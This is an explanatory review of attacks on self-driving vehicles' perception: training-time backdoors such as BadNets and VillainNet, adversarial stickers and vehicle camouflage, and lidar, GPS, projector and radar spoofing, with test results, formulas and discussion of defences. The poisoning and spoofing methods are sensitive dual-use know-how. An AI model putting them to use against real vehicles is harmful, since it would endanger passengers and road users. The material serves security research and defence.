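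Ruter's own remedy was to put a barrier between the supplier and the bus. The Yutong bus had only one outside connection to its critical functions, so Ruter could isolate the bus fairly easily, or delay incoming updates long enough to inspect them. Ruter warned that this would get harder as the next generation of buses became more integrated.

### How a backdoor gets into a trained model

An attacker could also put a backdoor in the model before the company installs it. The company would then send the backdoor to every car in its own correctly signed update.

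Planting one takes some access to the training process. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds a small mark *t* to each copy, and replaces the correct label *y* with a wrong one, *y*′. Training on the mixture teaches the model two things:

*f*(*x*) = *y* for an ordinary image, and *f*(*x* + *t*) = *y*′ for an image with the mark.

The model still passes its accuracy tests because ordinary test images don't contain the mark. When the attacker later puts the mark where a camera will see it, the model gives the wrong answer it learned. The mark can be very simple because, unlike an adversarial example, it doesn't have to exploit a weakness the model already had.

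*BadNets* (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a model, and showed that the company could train it to misread traffic signs carrying a particular mark, called a trigger. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. In one version of the attack, the trigger made the model label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Some neurons became active only when the trigger was in the image, while the rest behaved as usual.

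### VillainNet

A tester who suspects a backdoor can examine the model for signs of one. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make that search take more work. They targeted the *supernet*, a large network that can contain up to 10¹⁹ smaller *subnetworks* with shared parameters. A device can switch between subnetworks as conditions change. In the researchers' example, a car reads signs with a slow, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm, and with a faster, less accurate one in sunshine.

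Because the subnetworks share parameters, the researchers at first couldn't confine the backdoor to the one they were targeting. When they poisoned a supernet in the ordinary way, the backdoor worked almost every time in virtually every subnetwork, so a tester could have found it by examining any one of them. Training only the target subnetwork on poisoned images still left the backdoor in many others.

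Their solution was to train the target to obey the trigger while training other subnetworks to ignore it. At each step, the method minimises

*d* · *L*(other) + *p* · *L*(target).

*L*(target) measures how far the target is from giving the attacker's wrong label to an image with the trigger. *L*(other) measures how far a randomly chosen subnetwork is from giving the same image its correct label. *p* sets how much weight the attack gets, and *d*, between 0 and 1, measures how different the two subnetworks are. The more a subnetwork differs from the target, the more strongly training pushes it to behave correctly. The attacker may want subnetworks similar to the target to be infected too, because a car with so many options is unlikely to choose exactly the target.

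The attacker needs a lot of access. They must know the supernet's structure and how the device chooses a subnetwork, and they must be able to interfere with training. The researchers suggest an attacker could do this through a ready-made supernet that others download, a malicious employee, or malware on the training servers. The trigger must then be in view while the car is using the target subnetwork or one close to it.

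The tests used two supernets and two standard image collections, one of everyday objects and one of German traffic signs. The trigger was a coloured square. The widely quoted activation rate of 99% is typical of the better results. On traffic signs, the rate in the target subnetwork ranged from 75.0% to 99.3% for the smaller supernet and from 94.7% to 99.6% for the larger. Accuracy on unaltered signs stayed around 95%.

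To estimate how much effort detection would take, the researchers sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each poisoned supernet and counted those in which the backdoor was noticeable. On average, a tester would have to examine about 66 subnetworks to find one, hence the claim that detection takes 66 times as much effort. The number ranged from about 15 to 250 across the twelve cases, and was below 30 in half of them. That much testing is a nuisance, but perhaps a manageable one for a company that can spend more than a thousand hours of processor time training a supernet. However, the researchers checked for the backdoor using their own trigger, which a real tester wouldn't know, so finding it could be harder than these numbers suggest.

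VillainNet succeeded only at the component level, in experiments on stored images that involved no vehicle, tracker or planner. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Warn AI 'Blind Spot' Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* went much further, claiming that VillainNet gives attackers control of the targeted vehicle and that they could hold a taxi's passengers hostage and threaten to crash it. The Spanish newspaper Faro de Vigo's *Vehículos autónomos* repeated the warning that passengers could end up at an attacker's mercy. Making a model mislabel a sign does not let anyone steer the car, and a robotaxi with a detailed map might stop at the junction anyway. Oygenblik and colleagues acknowledge a practical gap between their method and real attacks.

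Georgia Tech also suggested that rainfall could trigger the attack, but in the experiments the backdoor needed the coloured square as well, and weather would at most determine which subnetwork was in use. This limits what such a backdoor could do to a fleet, because although every car might carry it, a sign marked with the square would affect them one at a time, as they drove past.

Other researchers doubt that visual marks are practical triggers on real roads. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a backdoor for cars driven by a single network, triggered by the movements of one or more nearby vehicles. An attacker could set it off by driving in a particular way, without putting anything on a sign.

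## Can stickers and fake signs make a car misread the road?

An attacker who can't plant a backdoor during training can still try to fool the finished model with a printed pattern. Researchers have been trying this since 2017, and have made commercial cars misread a speed limit, overlook a stop sign and follow a lane that did not exist. But a pattern that works on one car usually fails on another. The commercial cars in the main tests had only driver assistance, and the evidence about driverless cars comes mostly from simulation.

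### How a computer designs a sticker

The attacker starts with many pictures of a sign and a model whose internals they can inspect. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, described a method that later studies still use for comparison. It searches for the change *δ* that minimises

*λ*‖*M* · *δ*‖ + *P*(*δ*) + E[*J*(*f*(*x* + *T*(*M* · *δ*)), *y*′)].

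The mask *M* confines the change to chosen parts of the sign. The first term keeps the change small, and *λ* sets the weight of that term. *P* penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. *J* measures how far the model *f* is from giving *y*′, the wrong answer the attacker wants. E is again an average over many views *x* of the sign, and *T* fits the pattern to the sign in each view.

Some of the views were real photographs from different distances and angles, and others were computer-altered copies. Eykholt and colleagues used both because artificial changes alone may miss some physical effects. They also shaped the mask so that the stickers looked like graffiti, which people expect to see on road signs and tend to ignore.

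Changing *J* produces a different kind of attack. In a *hiding attack*, *J* measures the detector's confidence that a sign is there, so the search finds stickers that make the detector miss it. In an *appearing attack*, the attacker prints a whole poster, and *J* measures how far the detector is from reporting a sign that doesn't exist.

### Early tests on signs and lanes

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and tested a sign classifier they had built themselves. It gave the wrong answer they had chosen for 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. In one example, it classified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The researchers had driven a car with a camera towards the sign to imitate a self-driving car, but nothing in the car acted on the classifier's answer. MIT Technology Review later wrote, incorrectly,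 that Dawn Song, one of the team, had tricked a self-driving car with stickers.

A classifier is probably also an easier target than the detector in a car. A classifier receives a close-up of one sign and only has to label it, whereas a detector must find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a detector. A 2019 review article, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, still cited evidence that doctored signs posed no danger to detectors.

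In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Keen Lab tested whether lane markings could mislead a commercial car. The team already had full control of the Autopilot computer, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, so it could examine the vision software from the inside. An ordinary attacker would not have this access. When the researchers drew three tiny squares on a camera image, the software identified them as a lane with high confidence, according to a passage reproduced by Nexa (2019). On the road, small stickers made Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, detect a false lane and turn towards oncoming traffic, The Drive reported. Making it miss a real lane line took much heavier alteration.

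Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern and that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot Hack Raises New Self-Driving Car Concerns*.

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, designed a road patch that looked like dirt and tested it on a lane-keeping system, which is also driver assistance. The camera's angle to the patch changes as soon as the car starts to drift, so the pattern has to keep working as the attack moves the car. In their preliminary results, the system drove out of its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds. The full study, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), appeared at a security conference in 2021. According to Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*,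 the full study found that the attack made the car leave its lane within a driver's reaction time.

The security company McAfee used a simpler method, fooling two Teslas made in 2016 with a short strip of black tape. Its researchers began with optimised stickers and a webcam, then showed the cars a doctored 35 mph sign, which the cars read as 85. The researchers kept removing stickers until only the tape remained on the 3, and the display still showed 85. The tape had not been optimised by a computer and simply made the 3 look more like an 8.

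The Tesla's camera, an EyeQ3 made by Mobileye, passed its reading to the cruise control, and the car began to accelerate towards 85. The driver braked well before it reached that speed. The attack succeeded at the system level on a commercial car, but it seemed to work only with the first version of that cruise-control feature, and only if the driver double-tapped a lever to switch it on.

The trick failed on a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, although McAfee called that test very limited. Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* also reported that the newest Teslas had no Mobileye camera and did not appear to read signs. The older cars remained vulnerable, because neither Tesla nor Mobileye had announced plans to fix them. Fortune (2020) reported that McAfee did not consider this a serious risk to motorists, and McAfee itself called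 the work "highly academic".

### A test of four commercial cars

Until recently, each test of sign attacks on a commercial car covered only one or two models, so it was hard to tell how many cars on the road had the same weakness. To find out, the research group that had simulated stop-sign attacks in 2023 borrowed or rented four recent models from popular US brands (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). The cars were four of these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the makers, the researchers did not reveal which one they had left out or which result belonged to which car.

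The researchers chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. None of the original teams had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt each attack with advice from its designers. They optimised every attack on each of two public detectors, printed the stickers, and tried them on the cars. These were black-box transfer attacks, probably the only kind most real attackers could use.

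One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, making five functions to attack. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations, and the team tested each three times. They drove towards the signs at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit on passing it, because that is when the driver needed the information.

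The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The average for transfers in the original papers was 51.6%.

Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that could also read speed limits. The "100%" in the paper's abstract refers to two sticker designs on that one function, where the average success rate across all six designs was 33.3%. Earlier results were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The two that succeeded had previously transferred in only 18.9% and 46.1% of cases. The other had transferred in 89.8% and had fooled a commercial car in its designers' own test, but it failed against all four cars in this paper.

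With only three runs per combination, an attack that works one time in three would still fail every run about 30% of the time, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work. The researchers think more runs would probably not have changed the results, because each approach gave the car several chances to detect the sign and the outcome never varied. They also estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems generous, since the estimate counts every car sold by all five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four.

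The researchers also checked only what the cars displayed, not whether a missed sign would change how any of them drove. A driver who sees a stop sign can obey it even if the dashboard doesn't show it.

### Why adding a sign may be easier than hiding one

One likely reason for the failures is that many cars keep signs in memory. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory in every run. With this *spatial memorisation*, as the researchers call it, a car keeps its record of a sign until it has passed the sign's position, however long that takes, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object within about 3 seconds of losing sight of it.

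To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car has a chance to detect it, because one detection is enough for the car to remember it. A false sign only has to work once. Suppose the car gets *n* independent chances, and at each of them the attack succeeds with probability *p*. The probability of hiding the sign at all of them is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ.

A false sign fails only if the car misses it at every chance, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. It therefore succeeds with probability

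1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.9 and *n* is 10, the hiding attack works about 35% of the time and the false sign nearly 100%. Even if *p* is 0.1, the false sign works about 65% of the time. To hide a sign in nine approaches out of ten, the attacker would need a *p* of about 0.99.

In practice *p* changes as the car approaches, because stickers work better at some distances than at others. The measures that Wang and colleagues designed allow for this. They divide the approach into *k* segments and measure the success rate *fᵢ* in each. If a car can normally detect the sign from a distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs a time *t* to memorise a sign, it gets *d*/(*vt*) chances in all. The estimated success rates are

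- hiding a sign: ∏ *fᵢ*^(*d*/*kvt*)
- adding a false sign: 1 − ∏ (1 − *fᵢ*)^(*d*/*kvt*)

where ∏ means multiplying the results for all the segments together. If every *fᵢ* equals *p*, these become the simpler formulas, with *n* equal to *d*/(*vt*).

The estimates depend heavily on *t*, and the experiments showed only that *t* is at most about a second. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers 30 metres in about 2.7 seconds, so it gets roughly 3 chances if *t* is one second and more than 50 if *t* is a twentieth of a second, the shortest time the researchers considered. With *p* at 0.9, the success rate of a hiding attack could therefore range from about 75% to well under 1%. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over this range of times and over three speeds.

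Successive chances aren't independent either. A pattern that fools a car at 20 metres will probably also fool it at 19. Neither set of formulas accounts for this, so they probably make hiding a sign look harder than it is and passing off a false one look easier.

Wang and colleagues used their measures to re-score the three hiding attacks, this time against the detectors the attacks were designed for. One attack had hidden a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its score fell to 6.6%, largely because it worked only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Another attack's score fell from 47.5% to 5.2%. The third still scored 45.1%, so it remains a threat when the attacker knows the detector.

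The designers of the hiding attack had also made a false sign. When the researchers tried both on unfamiliar models, the hiding attack scored 12.4% and the false sign 64.2%. The hiding attack had ranked higher on the older frame-by-frame measure.

Memory doesn't fully explain the four cars' results, though. The car with the vulnerable stop-sign function was one of the three that remembered signs, and the car that didn't remember them resisted every attack. Differences between their detectors probably also mattered. The slow driving helped the cars too, because a car has five times as long to detect a sign at 5 miles per hour as at 25, so the stickers might work somewhat better at normal speeds.

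The team tested only hiding attacks on these cars, so the advantage of false signs is also still a prediction for them. Keen Lab's experiment fits the prediction, because adding a lane took less effort than erasing one. For attacks like McAfee's, which turn one sign into another, the effect of the car's memory depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work when the car is close to the sign, and if it doesn't, the attack has to work at the distance where the car first detects the sign.

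### From a misread sign to a driving error

Researchers mostly use simulation to find out whether a driverless car's other software can correct a misread sign. In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues made simulated cars run stop signs with stickers redesigned to account for the way a sign looks small for most of the approach and grows quickly at the end. At a constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has an apparent width *s* is proportional to 1/*s*². Earlier attacks had given every size equal weight and included distances too short for the car to stop in time. Correcting the weights alone raised the violation rate to about 20%, and leaving out those distances alone raised it to about 28%. Doing both raised it to 70%.

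Against one detector, the redesigned stickers made the car run the stop sign in 10% of trials at 25 miles per hour, 80% at 30 and 100% at 35. A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, where the stickers work better.

The original attacks had failed in the main simulations, but one stop-sign attack succeeded in 18% of runs on average when the researchers varied the braking and tracking settings at 35 miles per hour. They also tested a patterned T-shirt that another team had designed to hide its wearer from a detector. The original shirt led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version did so in about 82%. The simulation covered only camera detection, however, and a robotaxi's lidar might detect a pedestrian whom its cameras missed.

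In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues attacked three complete driving programs from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition held in a driving simulator. In these programs, a network chooses the car's path or issues steering and braking commands directly, so they are closer to single-network designs than to the modular systems that most surveys cover. The attackers knew the internals of each network but not the rest of the program. A patterned patch placed in the simulated scene made all three programs stop the car.

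Steering a car off course was much harder. The researchers tried to make two of the programs drive into the opposite lane or go straight on at a bend. The patch changed the direction the network chose, but the car kept to its route. Both programs compare the network's path with the next GPS point on the route and override the path if it strays too far. The separate controller that turns the path into steering commands can also offset some of the error. With the GPS rules switched off, the patch made one program's car leave its lane, but the other's stayed on course. In at least 30% of locations in the simulated town, the GPS rules alone made it impossible to steer one of the programs off course.

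This suggests that stopping a driverless car is easier than steering it off the road, at least when the car has a route to check against. An unexpected stop in fast traffic can still cause a crash. The experiment covered only two places in one simulated town, and the researchers turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch to make the attack easier to optimise. As far as the researchers know, none of the three programs drives a real vehicle.

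Small self-driving vehicles offer a cheaper way to test attacks on real hardware. Nguyen and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on two research platforms, JetRacer and Yahboom, which drove themselves at 1 to 2 metres per second. They interfered with the software and network or projected false lane lines onto the track, but did not test printed patterns. Repeatedly altering the camera images inside the vehicle's software put a heavy load on its computer, whereas the projected lines changed the steering with almost no extra load. A sticker should also add little load, so a monitor that checks for an overloaded computer would probably miss it.

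### Hiding a whole vehicle

Many recent perception models combine pictures from several cameras into a single overhead map of the surroundings, called a *bird's-eye view*. A small patch on a vehicle works poorly against these models because it covers too little of the vehicle to be effective from every angle. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, therefore covered a whole car with a pattern.

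To design the camouflage, the researchers fed a perception model simulated scenes with and without the car and compared the resulting overhead maps to find the parts the car affected. They then adjusted the pattern to make those parts look more like empty road. The car took up only about 3% of the map, and when the researchers optimised the pattern over the whole map instead, the camouflage had almost no effect.

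The researchers printed the pattern, stuck it onto a full-size Audi, and photographed the car with a six-camera platform from various distances and angles. They tested three models that had not been used to design the pattern. On average, these models missed 51.18% of the cars they had detected in ordinary paint once the camouflage was on. With an earlier camouflage, designed to fool single cameras, they missed about 36%.

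Lyu and colleagues conclude that their method can pose a severe safety threat in real-world applications, but their experiment only showed that it fooled a detection model on recorded images, without a tracker or a moving car that had to react. They also counted a car as missed if the model's box overlapped its true position too little, and a real driving system might still brake for a misplaced box. The model detected the camouflaged car in about half of the images, which might be enough for a tracker to keep a record of it, as happened with the stop signs. An attacker would also need a new pattern for each type of vehicle and would have to put the disguised vehicle in another car's path.

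## Can lasers, projected images and false radio signals deceive a vehicle's sensors?

Spoofing targets the sensor itself, for instance with false laser pulses or false satellite signals, while stickers and camouflage change the object being sensed. Researchers have used spoofing to hide objects from lidars on moving vehicles, and in one low-speed test they made a self-driving research vehicle hit a dummy car. Newer lidars have proved much better at resisting fake objects. Most of the tests also examined only the sensor or the detector, not the rest of the driving software, which might have corrected the error.

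### How lidar measures distance

If the echo of a lidar's infrared pulse returns after a time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, the distance to the object is

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2.

The division by two is there because the light travels to the object and back. An object 30 metres away returns an echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). If the lidar accepts a false echo 100 nanoseconds early, the error is

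300,000,000 m/s × 0.0000001 s / 2 = 15 m,

so the object appears to be 15 metres away instead of 30.

The lidar repeats this measurement in thousands of directions and combines the results into a *point cloud*, a three-dimensional set of points that a detector searches for cars and people. An *object injection* attack adds points in the shape of something that isn't there. *Object removal* displaces or scrambles the points of a real object so that the detector misses it. A third type of attack distorts enough of the point cloud to make the car miscalculate its own position.

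In the first lidar spoofing attack, in 2015, researchers captured the lidar's pulses and sent them back. A returned pulse can't arrive sooner than an ordinary echo from the spoofing device, so the fake object always appears farther away than the device. To make it appear closer, the attacker must send a pulse before the lidar's own pulse arrives. This requires predicting when the lidar will fire, which is possible with older lidars because they fire in a fixed rhythm. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, class this as a white-box attack because it requires knowledge of the lidar's firing pattern.

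### Creating an object that isn't there

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Zhou and colleagues tested whether false points could fool a self-driving car's software as well as its sensor. Working indoors with a stationary first-generation lidar, they could reliably create about 60 false points within an angle of 8 degrees. They added these points to a recording from roads in Sunnyvale, California, and ran it through Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source driving software. At first, none of their attempts, including a fake wall and a hundred random shapes, registered as an obstacle. A real vehicle nearby can return up to a thousand points, so 60 were too few to resemble one.

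They then searched for an adversarial example. With full knowledge of Apollo's detector, they looked for the rotation, distance and height of the false points that would make the detector most confident of an obstacle. With 60 points, they created an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead of the car about 75% of the time, and the detector always classified it as a vehicle. So few points were enough partly because Apollo flattened the point cloud into a grid seen from above. This lost some of the height information, so points reflected from the road surface could count towards the obstacle. In one case, 20 false points produced an obstacle made of 283 points.

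In Apollo's simulator, the fake vehicle made the car plan a stop from 43 km/h (27 mph) within one second. That is harder than most cars can brake, but the simulator had no physics engine and moved the car exactly as planned. In another simulated scene, the fake vehicle kept the car waiting after a traffic light turned green. Cao and colleagues acknowledged they had not shown that anyone could aim the laser at a car on a real road.

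*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) raised the number of false points to 200, with an attack that no longer required knowledge of the detector. Later studies tended to assume that an attacker could arrange 200 points in any shape.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested that assumption on nine older and newer lidars, with three types of detector trained on five datasets. It held for only one lidar, the first-generation Velodyne model that earlier researchers had nearly always used. On that model, a better spoofing device could place more than 6,000 points and draw recognisable cars and people. An attacker who can do that no longer needs an adversarial example, because the false points look like the object itself. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, so the attacker can't predict when to fire. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable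 to Attack, Study Finds* reported that the newer models were effective against fake objects.

### Making a real object disappear

Removing an object from a lidar's data takes less control than adding a false one. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues developed *high-frequency removal*, in which the attacker fires pulses much faster than the lidar does, without matching its timing. Most of the lidar's measurements pick up a false pulse, so the object appears only as random points. Randomising the lidar's timing offers little protection because the attacker doesn't need to predict it. The attack could scramble more than 5,000 points in an area 10 metres square, enough to hide five cars. However, the researchers tested it only on stationary lidars from up to 10 metres away.

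Hitting a moving vehicle from the roadside is much harder. At 100 metres, a one-degree aiming error means missing by about 1.7 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, found no earlier physical test in which the target moved faster than 5 km/h relative to the spoofing device, or was more than 15 metres away. To follow a target at longer range, they tracked the infrared light that its lidar has to keep sending out.

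Their device could aim at a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h (37 mph) from 110 metres away. High-frequency removal succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which the researchers took as its braking distance at that speed. If the hidden object is also about 20 metres away when the car first detects it, the car has barely enough room to stop. The researchers used a straight, flat road and placed the device at the lidar's height, so hills and bends would make the attack harder.

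To test how a self-driving car would respond, which the 60 km/h tests did not show, the team attacked a research vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle failed to detect an SUV-sized object in front of it and crashed into a parked dummy car. According to the researchers' project page, the vehicle drove at 5 km/h in the removal test to avoid damaging the facilities, and the experiments took place at night on a private road. The researchers say this was the first lidar spoofing attack on a vehicle controlled by driving software. The attack worked at the system level on a real vehicle, but the vehicle carried a first-generation lidar, and a robotaxi's cameras or radar might have detected the obstacle.

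### How well newer lidars resist

Some newer lidars also use *pulse fingerprinting*. Makers don't publish the details, but the lidar probably sends its pulses in pairs, varies the gap between them at random, and accepts an echo only if the gap matches. Fingerprinting reduced the success rate of high-frequency removal attacks to 2.1%.

Fingerprinting worked much less well against the next version of the attack. A lidar has to tolerate small timing errors, so a dense enough stream of false pulses will sometimes match the fingerprint by chance. Firing faster all the time overheated and weakened the laser, so Sato, Suzuki and colleagues concentrated the pulses on the moments when the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. This requires some knowledge of the lidar's scanning pattern. On three commercial lidars with fingerprinting, the attack removed at least 96% of the points in a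 window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

Against a vehicle moving at 60 km/h, the new version of the attack succeeded every time until the vehicle was 40 metres away. If the attack stopped working there, the car would still have 20 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, before it had to brake to stop in time. A lidar that scans ten times a second could complete roughly a dozen scans in that time.

A more complicated fingerprint would be harder to match, but it would need more pulses. Doubling the number of pulses would double the laser's average power, which could endanger people's eyes. Lidars that use more power for authentication also can't detect objects as far away. Cao and colleagues noted that two other protections, narrowing a lidar's field of view and filtering out unwanted light, also reduce its range and sensitivity.

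Software has difficulty repairing lidar data after a jamming attack. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), existing protections don't reliably prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian, and false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone. The paper proposes reconstructing the scene from the full light signal that reaches the sensor.

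Fingerprinting also checks only the light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) used electromagnetic interference to disturb the electronics inside a lidar, including the circuits that receive echoes and the parts that steer the beam. Such interference can even switch a lidar off, according to Zhang and colleagues. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines malware hidden in the lidar that an attacker activates from a distance with a signal. The attacker doesn't have to keep a laser aimed at a moving vehicle, but someone first has to get the malware into the lidar.

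### Misleading a car about its own position

Self-driving cars can also use lidar to find their position through *scan matching*. The software looks for the position and heading at which the latest point cloud best fits a map or earlier scans. Let *pᵢ* be the points in the scan and *T* a possible shift and rotation. The software searches for the *T* that minimises

Σ *e*(*T pᵢ*)²,

where *e* is the distance between a moved point and the nearest matching part of the map. If there are buildings on every side, even a small shift makes the fit worse. Next to one long, plain wall, the software can tell how far the car is from the wall but not how far along it.

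In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used this weakness to find where an attack would do the most damage. For each place on a route, they calculated the direction in which the fit was weakest and which points kept the estimate from slipping that way. A place was vulnerable if most of those points lay within the roughly 80 degrees that one spoofing device could cover. In simulation, placing the device this way produced errors 12.6 times as large as random placement when the attack removed points, and 15.4 times as large when it injected false ones.

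They then tested the attack outdoors on a ground robot with a first-generation lidar, from up to 50 metres away. The position estimates from three popular localisation programs were off by 4.2 to 8.4 metres in removal attacks and by 2.8 to 4.8 metres in injection attacks. The paper's headline claim of errors of at least 4.2 metres applies only to removal. Even the smallest error was far more than the 0.74 metres a car can drift from the middle of a highway lane before reaching its edge.

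The conditions favoured the attacker. The robot located itself by lidar alone, without satellite navigation or motion sensors, and followed a route the attacker knew in advance. The researchers also limited the lidar's range to 50 metres, which left the robot with fewer landmarks. A fixed bus route might be similarly predictable, but a robotaxi works out its position from several sources.

A later version of the attack seems to depend less on favourable surroundings. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used patterns of false points that change over time, and reported much better results in cities and indoors, where ordinary spoofing often fails. They also developed a defence that compares the lidar's position estimate with one calculated from motion sensors. It accurately detected the attacks and reduced the resulting drift, though the motion sensors' small errors build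 up over time.

The main lidar tests differed widely in distance, speed and the type of lidar:

| Test | Lidar | Distance and vehicle speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | First generation | Stationary, indoors | Fake vehicle about 75% of the time, in recorded road data |
| Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues | Nine models, both generations | Up to 10 m, stationary | Freely chosen shapes on one older model; removal on both generations |
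| Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, original removal attack | Effective mainly without fingerprinting | Aimed from 110 m, 60 km/h | At least 96% success until 20 m away |
| Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, new removal attack | Newer generation, with fingerprinting | 60 km/h | 100% success until 40 m away |
| Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, vehicle running Autoware | First generation | 5 km/h | Crash into a dummy car |
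| Nagata and colleagues, 2025 | First generation | Up to 50 m, speed not stated | Position errors of 2.8 to 8.4 m |

### False satellite signals

A GPS or other satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint at ground level, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations timed to indicate a different place. In a *carry-off* attack, the attacker first aligns the imitations with the real signals, gradually strengthens them until the receiver follows them, and then changes their timing to shift the calculated position. Armies use the same basic technique against drones.

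A self-driving car normally combines the satellite position with lidar and motion sensors, and gives more weight to whichever is more certain at the time. In a simplified case with two sources, let *L* be the lidar position, *G* the satellite position, and *σ_L* and *σ_G* their typical errors. The combined position is

(1 − *k*) × *L* + *k* × *G*, where *k* = *σ_L*² / (*σ_L*² + *σ_G*²).

Suppose the typical error is 10 centimetres for lidar and 1 metre for satellite positioning. Then *k* is about 0.01, and a satellite position that is wrong by 10 metres shifts the combined position by only about 10 centimetres. If the lidar's typical error rises to 1 metre, *k* rises to 0.5, and the same false satellite position shifts the combined position by 5 metres.

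In FusionRipper, an attack published in 2020, the attacker sends false satellite signals and exploits moments when the satellite position outweighs the better sensors. According to Zhang and colleagues, this made the estimated position drift far enough to take a car off the road, even though the car combined several sensors. The attacker has to start with small errors and increase them gradually, because the software would reject a sudden jump. The main difficulty is keeping this up against a moving car, and the attacker can often control the false position only to within a few metres.

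A convincing false signal is harder to produce if the vehicle compares several receivers or checks its satellite position against motion sensors. Motion sensors can also be fooled, because sound at the right frequency can shake their tiny moving parts and produce false readings. But the attacker has to be close to the sensor and well aligned with it, so this attack is less practical against a car in traffic.

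### Projected images and false radar echoes

A projector can create a "phantom" on a road or wall, such as a picture of a person or a lane line. A camera records the light from the picture much as it would light from a real object. Lidar measures only the surface the picture is projected on, so the trick mainly threatens vehicles that rely on cameras. Daylight tends to wash out a projected image.

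Unlike a sticker, a projected image can disappear as soon as it has had its effect. Zhang and colleagues describe one attack, SLAP, that switches the projector on and off in short bursts to evade anomaly-detection software. Other researchers have used projected patterns to make a tracker follow the wrong object or to slow down a detector. Nguyen and colleagues misled small vehicles with projected lane lines, but the vehicles moved only at walking pace.

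Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and carmakers use it for automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings. An attacker who imitates its signal can create a false object or make a real one appear in the wrong place or direction. Hiding an object takes a signal strong enough to overwhelm the receiver, which gets harder with distance. As with lidar, one defence is to vary the signal at random, here by changing its pattern of frequencies. But attackers don't always need to know the pattern in advance, because they can sometimes estimate it from the signals they receive.

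### From a false reading to a dangerous manoeuvre

Zhang and colleagues traced how errors caused by attacks like these would spread through a car's software. For each of the 121 papers they reviewed, they asked how precisely the attacker could control the error, whether it would last from one sensor frame to the next, and how close to the car it would appear. The error's effect then depends on what the other sensors show and what the planning software does with the result. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation they examined, only 4 had been tested with several sensors combined.

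The survey's worked example is a fake vehicle meant to make a car brake for no reason. The lidar detector must report the fake, the combined lidar and camera result must follow the lidar even if the cameras show an empty road, and the fake must last long enough to affect the car's plan. The obvious place for the fake, just in front of the car, is also the hardest, because a nearby vehicle fills a wide angle with closely spaced points. Zhang and colleagues consider a fake within 5 metres difficult to create against modern sensors and robust detectors.

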